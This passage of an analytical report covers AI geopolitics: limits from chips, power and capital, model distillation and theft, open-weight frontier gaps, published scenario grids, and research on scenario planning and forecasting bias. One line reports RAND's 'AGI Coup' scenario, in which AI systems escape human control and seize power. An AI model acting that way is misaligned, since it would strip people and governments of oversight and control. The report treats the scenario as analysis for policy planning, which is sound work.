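The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck, in its account of a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI computing power. Each view may be right for different borrowers, since a smaller company without a rich supplier to guarantee its debts would have to either pay more for loans or build less.

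The evidence from Anthropic also comes from a boom. Its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. In June, Epoch calculated that five of the largest technology companies would soon be investing more than their operations brought in. If demand for AI fell sharply, the borrowers might miss payments just as their guarantors were losing business. Google and Broadcom have other sources of income, but lenders could still become much more cautious, which could make money the binding limit within months.

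There is less evidence on skilled staff. Segal writes that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of the world's top researchers. America's advantage therefore depends partly on whether foreigners are willing and able to work there. The US government could quickly weaken that advantage with a visa rule, or with another order like the one in June 2026 that barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models.

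A middle power can buy a useful amount of compute without coming near the leaders. Japan's government and industry are working with Nvidia on a national project with 27,500 Rubin chips. By the same formula and assumptions, these could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days, which is above CFG's threshold but only 7% of what the one-gigawatt data centre could do. The Gulf states have energy and capital, but their data centres are at risk of attack. According to Chatham House, Iran targeted American-owned data centres there in early 2026.

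### A leading company and a smaller rival

Epoch AI estimates from the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed that the company had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips, apparently at the end of 2025. That is nearly twice the computing capacity Huawei will produce in all of 2026. For a company of this size, the scarcest resource may be sites that already have permits and a large power connection. Anthropic used several developers partly so that it could prepare many such sites at once.

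Smaller rivals lack chips and the money to buy them. The French company Mistral announced a multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft in July 2026 and, according to Nvidia, will use "thousands" of Rubin chips. If it devoted 10,000 of them to one model for 100 days, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ calculations, a fortieth of the total for the one-gigawatt data centre.

A Chinese rival may also have trouble using the chips it has. Epoch reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. Software that cuts the share of time chips spend on useful work from 40% to 20% has the same effect as losing half the chips. This limit may be easing. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Techbuzzchina examines that claim in detail in *The DeepSeek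 Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

### Three ways to copy a model

A company can have far more compute than its rivals and still lose its lead quickly if they can copy what it builds.

A developer can distil a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. It still needs chips and a reasonably capable model to start from, but it avoids much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

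The dispute is partly about how much distillation matters. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect answers, but this would help them less if distillation is only one of several factors. All three sources spoke anonymously, and the US government has an interest in an explanation that supports tighter controls.

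Stealing a model's weights saves more, because the thief gets the finished model and needs chips only to run it. The copy will fall behind, though, unless the thief can also improve it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. Planners who write a scenario in which one country keeps a long lead must therefore explain how that country protects its weights.

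The third way is open release, in which the developer gives the weights away. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Middle powers can use such models without paying to train them, as long as companies like Moonshot keep releasing them.

### How far behind the followers are

The frontier gap, or how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, measures how long a lead lasts in practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several estimates of this gap. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another from Britain's AI Security Institute. The most recent estimate is in AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

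| Ability | Gap | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, across many tests | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking and cyber defence | 4–7 months | August 2026 | AI Security Institute, in Semafor |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking and cyber defence | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| General, across many tests | About 3 months | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |

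The gap varies by skill because developers improve some skills faster than others. It also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on new work.

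Developers can also choose which tests to report. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted the results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot could therefore appear to have caught up or not, depending on which American model is used for comparison.

Even a correct figure for the gap between open-weight and closed models is easy to misread as the time open-weight models need to catch up. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the gap as the time between a model's release and the earlier date when a closed model first reached the same score. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months before. But Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know how long open-weight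 models would take to reach that score. The 3.4 months is the age of the ability that GLM-5.2 matched, and catching up with the current leader may take much longer.

A ministry choosing software may care more about whether a model is good enough than about how far it trails the best one. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, so attackers do not need the best model for this.

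### Which limits will last until 2030

China will probably remain unable to make enough advanced chips until 2030. Huawei would need better circuit-printing machines and much more memory, and it cannot get either quickly by spending more. Most middle powers are also unlikely to host an American-sized AI industry by then, because they would have to add tens of gigawatts of power and pay for the data centres that use it. Planners can leave out scenarios in which China or most middle powers overcome these limits within a few years, but they should keep watching for a breakthrough in Chinese chip-making.

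Other limits could change much sooner. The US government could let China buy millions of Nvidia chips, or further restrict which chips it can buy and rent. American officials could approve power lines faster. A middle power could pay for one or two large data centres, or attract researchers with better salaries and visas. Planners need scenarios in which these limits change, because spending or policy could change them.

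Experts disagree about whether electricity or capital will slow American companies first, how much distillation helps Chinese companies, and how much a shortage of chips matters. Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. Copying may help explain why the gap is so small, as may the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. A developer may also be able to stay close to the frontier with relatively few chips, and the shortage may mainly limit how many people can use its models and how many experiments it can run. If so, stricter export controls would do more to slow the spread of Chinese AI than to lengthen America's lead.

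## Critical uncertainties: the questions that divide published AI scenarios

After ruling out futures that limits on chips, electricity and money make impossible, planners still face open questions, such as how much distillation helps Chinese companies. They call an open question a *critical uncertainty* if its answer would change the right decision. To build scenarios from it, they turn it into an *axis* by giving it two or more values. For example, "how far will open-weight models trail the best closed ones?" might become "less than six months in 2029" and "more than eighteen months in 2029". Planners skip the range in between because they want futures that differ enough to test a choice. The date and numbers let readers agree on which future has arrived.

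CFG kept nine questions, but most groups keep two or three, so one poor choice can spoil the whole set.

### What makes a good axis

An uncertainty makes a good axis if its outcome would change the decision. For example, the health ministry discussed earlier, which must choose an AI system to use in its hospitals until 2031, might give each of two options a score out of ten in each of two futures. The scores are invented.

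| Option | American access stays open | Washington cuts access |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with an American company | 9 | 1 |
| Downloaded model on the ministry's own servers | 6 | 6 |

The question of American access passes the test because the better option depends on the answer. Which country will sell the most AI worldwide might matter a great deal to Washington, but that question fails the test for the ministry if the same option is better whatever the answer.

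The ministry can also calculate how much it would gain from knowing in advance whether a cut-off will happen. If the two futures are equally likely, the contract averages 5 points and the downloaded model 6, so the ministry would choose the model. If it knew the answer before choosing, it would take the better option each time and average (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5, a gain of 1.5 points. If a cut-off had only a 10% chance, the ministry would choose the contract without knowing the answer, averaging 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Knowing the answer would raise the average to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, a gain of only 0.5. An unlikely future usually deserves less attention, unless it would be disastrous.

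Axes should also be independent. A wide frontier gap, for example, should be as likely with fast AI progress as with slow progress:

P(wide gap | fast progress) = P(wide gap | slow progress).

Suppose instead that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that a wide gap has an 80% chance if progress is fast but only a 20% chance if it is slow. The four worlds then have these probabilities:

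| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 40% | 10% |
| Slow progress | 10% | 40% |

A grid gives all four worlds equal space, though two of them have a combined chance of only 20%. If fast progress always produced a wide gap and slow progress never did, only two worlds would be possible and one axis would be enough.

Finally, an axis should describe something that makes a choice succeed or fail, not the success or failure itself. The ministry would learn nothing from an axis for whether hospitals have reliable AI in 2031, because every option would look good in the scenarios where they do and bad in the scenarios where they don't.

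### Outcomes used as axes

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures. They assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and ask how it could change the balance of power. They reviewed research and industry statements, drafted some scenarios, and discussed these in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They also drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method for finding the assumptions a plan depends on. They chose high-impact futures over likely ones because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it.

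Pavel and colleagues revised their scenarios in response to interviews. Their drafts had sorted futures by whether governance "wins" or "loses". Interviewees repeatedly raised the question of how many actors would be able to build AGI, so this became one axis. They also disliked treating the result as a simple American win or loss, so the other axis has four outcomes.

| | The United States gains power | Its adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development halts |
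|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race to build AGI** | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: America and its allies adopt AGI quickly and restrict rivals' chips. | *Cold War 2*: China builds equally good AGI, and America loses its economic and military edge. | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and states, companies and criminals all use it. | *The Corked Bottle*: after an accident, a treaty slows development, though Washington and Beijing both cheat. |
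| **One actor leads** | *The New '90s*: the US government and American companies control AGI, with rivals over a year behind. | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits authoritarian rule, and China spreads it abroad. | *The AGI Coup*: AGI systems escape human control and take power. | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling behind permanently and risks war over Taiwan. |

Pavel and colleagues give general advice for all the futures rather than a separate policy for each. They recommend that America keep its lead in research and talent, build alliances around shared rules for AGI, and develop safety measures.

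The columns of this grid are outcomes, and all four appear in both rows, so the grid would look the same if the number of actors made no difference to who gains power. Pavel and colleagues nevertheless say they designed the scenarios to show how crucial centralisation is. Their evidence for this comes from the opinions of the people they interviewed.

The New '90s and The AGI Coup differ mainly in whether developers can make AGI do what people intend. The democratic coalition succeeds because the allies can restrict chips and other inputs, while in The Wild Frontier nobody can restrict them and AGI is easy to build. China benefits in Authoritarian Advantage because AGI gives autocrats near-perfect surveillance and the honest advice that their subordinates are often afraid to offer. A planner could turn these causes into three yes-or-no questions: whether developers can control AGI, whether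 it is easy to build, and whether it favours authoritarian governments. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, and the planner could then work out who gains power in each.

The number of actors also depends partly on what happens within a scenario. In The New '90s, AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes control of AI development. The line between the rows is unclear too. Cold War 2, which has two rival states, is in the row for several actors, but The AGI Coup, in which a few companies race one another, is in the row for a single leader.

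Pavel and colleagues concede that the axes "are not fully independent", since political decisions can shape how many actors build AGI. They list the main assumptions behind each scenario so that readers can judge them, and they do not claim to cover every future. They also warn that most of their interviewees were AI experts, who may have given technical factors too much weight. The scenarios are still useful as a list of shocks to prepare for, which is close to what Pavel and colleagues wanted, but they are a poor guide to which policies would prevent those shocks.

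CNAS makes better use of a result to divide scenarios. Like RAND, it takes AGI as given, but instead of crossing two axes it divides the competition into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to building it, one has it, and both have it. Who has AGI depends on policies that governments chose years before, but an official who must respond on the day China builds it cannot change those policies. For that official, China's AGI is a condition, so it can properly divide one scenario from another. RAND's outcomes could do the same for decisions that Washington will make after power has shifted, but most of RAND's advice is about what to do beforehand.

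CNAS also separates who builds AGI from how much power it brings, two questions that RAND's columns combine. A state would gain power only if AGI did valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which it might not always do. CNAS considers five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military abilities, loss of control over the AI, and effects on domestic politics.

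The CNAS phases do not specify which country gets AGI first, although Washington would need very different plans for an American lead and a Chinese one. CNAS acknowledges that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it, in which case officials would not know which plan to use. CNAS also says it is not judging whether AGI will arrive, but its phases include no future in which AGI stays out of reach. They therefore cannot help officials decide how much to put on near-term and long-term bets on AI, which CNAS advises Washington to balance.

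### Axes that depend on one another

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, do allow for a future without superintelligence. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student, has built AI systems for the US government. In their view, people who argue about AI policy often disagree because each has silently assumed a different future. Their essay, which appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, asks three questions:

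- Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that it reaches limits for a while and is much better at some tasks than others?
- Will it be easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to build the best models, or does it plan to imitate them and spread cheap versions?

The answers combine into eight worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman suggest a strategy for each one.

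| AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them, and work with Beijing to avoid losing control of AI. |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down where safety requires it, and share access with allies selectively. |
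| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier, but strengthen defences against cyber and biological attack. |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide whether to hold back. If not, use a brief lead to build defences and safeguards. |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and manufacturing for the long term, and get American systems into wide use early. |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to improve safety, medicine and education. |
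| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American systems central to foreign policy, and consider releasing safe versions openly. |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default, and let expected revenue guide investment. |

The answers to these questions change some decisions. Strict export controls are essential if superintelligence is near, catching up is hard and China is racing. If AI is bounded and easy to copy, Sullivan and Feldman think the controls would do less good and in extreme cases might hurt American companies' efforts to spread their systems. Sullivan was in office when the United States introduced its controls on AI chips in 2022, so it is to his credit that the essay includes worlds where the controls would not work well.

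Whether China races to build advanced AI matters more in some worlds than in others. If superintelligence is near and hard to copy, China's choice helps determine whether Washington needs a Manhattan Project. If AI is bounded and easy to copy, the advice is mostly to spread American systems whether or not China races, so a planner with little time could merge the two worlds that differ only in China's choice.

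Sullivan and Feldman grant that China's choice depends on the other two axes, because Beijing will decide whether to race partly by judging how fast AI is improving and how hard it is to catch up. They expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. Worlds where superintelligence is near and China holds back are therefore probably less likely, and shorter-lived, than they appear in the grid.

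Those worlds are still possible, because China's choice depends on what its leaders believe, and they could be wrong. Russia's leaders misjudged the war they were about to start in 2022, and Chinese leaders could similarly fail to see that superintelligence was close. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so.

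To counter oversimplification, Sullivan and Feldman suggest that officials think in probabilities along each axis and redraw the grid when evidence changes. They also rightly argue that even a rough grid forces officials to confront their assumptions. But thinking in probabilities along each axis could mislead officials who multiply separate estimates for linked axes. In the earlier example, fast progress and a wide gap each had a 50% chance. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of both, but the true figure was 40%. Officials should estimate the odds of each world directly, or ask how likely China is to race *if* superintelligence is near.

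The essay also gives no number for when catching up counts as hard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Sullivan put the American lead over China at about six months in October. That lead may be too short to matter much if AI is bounded, but it could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself. An official therefore has to take a view on AI progress before placing a six-month lead on the catching-up axis.

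Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, ask what middle powers should do. They use two axes, the speed of AI progress and the frontier gap, to define four worlds: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Huge amounts of compute produce large improvements, and the leading companies learn to prevent distillation and protect their methods. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly by enforcing export controls, and pulls further ahead of China. As models become more useful for hacking and war, the US government restricts access to the best ones, perhaps giving allied governments special access. A middle power may then keep its access only if the United States needs something from it, such as a part of the chip supply chain.

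These axes affect which AI strategy a middle power should choose. Some middle powers want their own models, some want to build one together, and others want to adopt AI quickly or control a chokepoint. Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that few governments have considered how their strategy would do outside the future they expect. Eight months earlier, in *The Race Worth Winning*, also for Carnegie, Leicht and Ball (2026) had recommended adapting frontier AI to a country's government and economy, where they thought middle powers could compete and even lead. That is good advice for a country that can count on access to frontier AI. In Chokepoint World, it would leave the country's hospitals and ministries dependent on models that Washington could withdraw, unless the country had also secured some leverage.

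Winter-Levy concedes that the two axes are linked through compute. He and his co-authors reply that the grid is a guide to the range of possibilities, and that the world may move from one box to another. A planner could make the cause of this link an axis by asking whether progress will depend mainly on compute, which few can afford, or on ideas, which others can copy. Fast progress would probably come with a wide gap if it depends on compute and a narrow one if it depends on ideas.

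American policy is a bigger omission. In Chokepoint World, restrictions follow from a large gap and powerful models. But Washington cut off access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, when the best open-weight models were only about four months behind in general ability. Winter-Levy and his co-authors treat that order as the start of the regime they describe. The order is also evidence that the United States may restrict access when the gap is small, so a government that relies on American models should consider a cut-off in all four worlds.

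### OpenAI's interest in its own axes

OpenAI published its scenarios around the end of 2025. *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, written by Brannen for the company's Intelligence and Investigations team, looks only two years ahead. Its two drivers are compute and AI adoption. According to DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, its chart measures both from the American side.

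| | High American adoption and diffusion | Low American adoption and diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **High American compute relative to China** | *America's AI Century*: the United States solves its infrastructure problems and leads in models and sales. | *China's AI+ World*: America keeps building, but China gains customers with cheap, adaptable models. |
| **Low American compute relative to China** | *The US Standard*: American building slows, but other countries trust American companies more. | *Global AI with Chinese Characteristics*: looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American slowdown put China ahead. |

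Adoption has the same defect as RAND's outcomes. Brannen asks who will lead the world in AI and defines leadership largely by who wins consumers, companies and governments as customers, so the adoption axis comes close to restating the question. The axes are also linked, because a company needs compute to serve its customers, and their payments help it buy more compute.

He proposes watching China's progress on compute, market shares in different countries, and adoption within the United States and China. Market shares and domestic adoption are what the adoption axis measures, so they would show which future had arrived but might give little warning.

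OpenAI would profit from both American successes in the grid. In a June policy paper, OpenAI (2025) argued that more infrastructure was vital to keep the world using American rather than Chinese AI, and promoted a programme to help other countries build data centres and offer their citizens a customised ChatGPT. In a September paper, OpenAI (2025) warned of an "Electron Gap", noting that China accounted for more than half of the world's electricity growth in 2024 and the United States for 12%. In the company's best future for America, the country removes obstacles to building data centres and the world buys American AI. None of the four addresses whether American companies might build more data centres than they can pay for.

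This interest does not make the axes wrong. Sullivan and Feldman, who do not write for an AI company, also call compute the foundation of AI capability and stress spreading American systems abroad. Brannen has China come out ahead in two of the four futures and says that none is inevitable. An unsigned Chinese commentary on *AI Global Scenario-Planning* accepts the same four futures but treats China's AI+ World as the most likely, and advises China to concentrate on cheap, widely used AI, advice that would suit OpenAI's competitors.

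The grid leaves out the speed of AI progress. OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* calls the spread between plausible futures "unusually large", with some forecasters expecting gradual improvement and others sudden jumps. The grid's two-year horizon partly excuses the omission, since less can change in two years than in ten. But a sudden jump within those two years could matter more to a government than which country had sold more AI.

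### What the five sets assume

The sets differ partly because each has a different decision-maker in mind.

| Set | Who decides | What it treats as fixed | Whether companies act independently | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | US policymakers | AGI is possible and transformative. | It varies: they race one another in The AGI Coup but work closely with Washington in The New '90s. | Futures in which AGI proves impossible or unimportant |
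| Sullivan and Feldman | The US government | China is America's only serious rival at the frontier. | Largely: Washington can steer them with money, rules and signals. | Whether superintelligence would be safe, which they suggest as a later axis |
| CNAS | US policymakers, with some advice for allies | AGI exists or is imminent. | No: the phases assign AGI to states. | Futures without AGI, and a company or third country that has it |
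| Winter-Levy and co-authors (Carnegie) | Governments of middle powers | The United States and China have most of the researchers, compute and investment. | Partly: they develop and protect their models, but Washington can control foreign access. | American access policy as a separate axis |
| Brannen (OpenAI) | Mainly US policymakers | Only two countries can build AI at scale. | Yes in America, where private companies lead; the Chinese state coordinates its industry. | The speed of AI progress, and too much investment in compute |

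RAND, Sullivan and Feldman, and Carnegie all ask in some form whether others can reproduce the leader's models, so this question is a strong candidate for any new set of scenarios. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three works come from American policy circles and their authors probably read much of the same research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of foreign policy experts, uses a different grid of four worlds.

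None of the five makes the behaviour of AI companies an axis, although a company could refuse a government's terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, or go out of business. Sullivan and Feldman expect many AI companies to fail if superintelligence is easy to copy, because investors would see their profits vanish. A hospital with a long contract with one of these companies could then lose its AI system even if the US government had not ordered it.

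## Plausibility and probability: how scenarios affect judgement

Planners call a scenario plausible if it could happen, whether or not it is likely. Readers easily confuse plausibility with probability. A planner can make a scenario more convincing by adding causes, names and dates, but each addition makes it less likely, because one more thing has to come true.

### The arithmetic of a five-step story

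The probability that two events both happen cannot be higher than the probability that one of them happens:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A).

P(B | A) is the chance of B if A happens, and it is at most 1. The *conjunction error* is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts.

Suppose the health ministry's planners write a story that ends with a second American cut-off, and they give each step a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened.

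| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| 1. AI keeps improving at its recent pace until 2029. | 70% |
| 2. One American company pulls more than a year ahead of the best open-weight models. | 49% |
| 3. Criminals use its best model to shut down a large American hospital group. | 34% |
| 4. Congress gives the president clear authority to restrict foreign use of AI models. | 24% |
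| 5. Washington cuts off foreign hospitals. | 17% |

Each step looks like a fairly safe bet, but the whole story would fail about five times in six.

The ministry should put the chance of a cut-off higher than the scenario's 17%, because Washington might act for some other reason, as it did in June 2026. If there is a 20% chance of a cut-off whenever one of the first four steps fails, the total is 0.17 + 0.76 × 0.20, or about 32%, nearly twice the probability of the scenario itself.

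The same difference exists between a box in a grid of scenarios and the story that planners write for it. Winter-Levy's Chokepoint World is both a box, which covers any future with fast AI progress and a large frontier gap, and a detailed story about what companies and Washington do in such a future. Someone could give the box a 40% chance and the story 10% without contradiction, so a probability for "Chokepoint World" means little unless we know which one it refers to.

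### Forecasters in Istanbul

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people who forecast for a living make the conjunction error. Their subjects were 115 people attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The forecasters also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, but the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36% chance. (These are geometric means, which limit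 the effect of a few very high answers.)

The two averages cannot both be right, but no forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low.

Tversky and Kahneman also asked 115 students to compare the two possibilities directly. The students judged whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second possibility can't be more likely than the first, but 58% chose it. When the question was about two different men, one who had had a heart attack and one who was over 55, the share who made the error fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks apparently misled the students. Tversky and Kahneman think that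 people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than how likely both are to occur, and that the first judgement raises the second.

This is awkward for scenario planners, who try to give every development a cause. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but thought they could be highly misleading as the main way of estimating probabilities.

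They also warned that scenarios draw attention away from outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. If the ministry's AI system could fail for any of ten unrelated reasons, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A planner who wrote a separate story for each reason might dismiss all ten as too unlikely to matter.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

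Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, tried scenario exercises on experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005; results summarised in Econlib 2006). He asked the experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave the different outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

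The experts had replaced one abstract possibility, the break-up of Canada, with several vivid ones. In one, Quebec secedes and Alberta then considers joining the United States. Each story seemed quite likely on its own, and the experts found it hard to keep the alternatives in mind.

The scenario exercises led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas foxes, and those who rely on one big theory hedgehogs. Foxes generally forecast better, but in these exercises the foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the strange possibilities.

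Dividing every probability by 1.58 brings the total to 100%, so an outcome with 40% gets about 25%. But if the exercise inflated the strangest outcomes most, their probabilities will still be too high relative to the others. Averaging across people may remove more of the error. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that the average error in intelligence analysts' probabilities fell by 61% after researchers made the probabilities coherent and then combined them.

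### Wider ranges and greater confidence

Advocates of scenarios usually worry more about overconfidence. When people forecast a quantity and give a range, the range is usually too narrow. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, suggested using one bias to counteract another: if a vivid story makes an unusual outcome feel more likely, it might also make people less certain of their favourite forecast.

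Schoemaker's subjects were MBA students who forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, and they widened their ranges after using scenarios. Overconfident people should widen their ranges, but this does not show that the students' judgement improved. A 90% range should contain the true value nine times in ten, and it can be too wide as well as too narrow. Schoemaker also had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they had thought about the question for longer.

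Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group. They gave 186 undergraduates one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then asked them to forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Students who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts, and those who had read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who had read one. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since someone can give a wider range and feel surer of it. Both measured how people felt about their forecasts, so neither shows that the forecasts became more accurate.

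### Better decisions or different decisions

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented in another way. The study also found that scenario planning led to better decisions than traditional planning tools, but the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

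Most of these experiments used students, who may not react as experienced officials would. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) worked with transport executives, government planners and other specialists at three American agencies. The experts judged whether the agencies should invest in particular roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They gave their views before a scenario workshop, after studying one scenario, and after discussing all the scenarios.

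At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements had changed by the end, but average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four ways of funding each type of infrastructure, ranging from fixed projects to a general budget. Fixed projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50% of their choices.

Phadnis and colleagues had no control group either, so some of the judgements might have changed anyway. Flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain, but it costs money, and nobody will know for decades whether the more flexible choices were better.

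The experts were assigned to scenarios at random. When a single scenario changed an expert's view of an investment, the view usually became more favourable if the investment was useful in that scenario and less favourable if it was wasteful. A minister who reads only one AI scenario is therefore likely to lean towards whatever works in it, even if an adviser picked it by chance. Showing people a second scenario also affects their judgement. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people's forecasts for a best or worst case shifted when they also saw the opposite case, although what would happen in one case does not depend on the other.

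Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, tested scenarios in a strategy game with several rounds. People often keep using a strategy after it has stopped working, and scenario analysis reduced the harm from this habit. The study measured the players' improvement independently of their own opinions. However, the game required players to change strategy to succeed. In a game that rewarded patience, the same exercise might have made them give up a good strategy too soon.

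### Experiments that scored accuracy

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students in Turkey to forecast demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of past sales. The researchers had created the data so that demand varied at random around 125 units, which meant 125 was always the best forecast. Students who saw only the graphs missed it by 17 units on average. Those who also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario missed by about 24. Almost everyone underestimated how much demand varied, with or without scenarios.

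Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. If sales had just risen, the optimistic scenario seemed to confirm a trend that did not exist. A reader of AI scenarios could make the same mistake after an impressive new model comes out. But the experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, because by design they contained no information about future sales, whereas a real scenario might draw attention to a cause that past data do not show.

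The best evidence that scenarios can improve accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date.

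The researchers graded them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. The table gives average first-year scores for people who worked alone, on questions open for at least a month.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
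| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the groups, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training. The gains were small but easy to obtain, and random assignment makes it likely that the training caused them. It is less clear whether imagining futures helped, because the scenario course also taught people to use decision trees, to avoid predicting too much change, and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. Tetlock, one of the researchers, had seen his experts make that last error.

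The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, much less time than most scenarios cover. So there is fair evidence that a course on scenarios can slightly improve short-term forecasts, but no comparable evidence for scenarios about 2030 or 2035.

### Whether to attach probabilities

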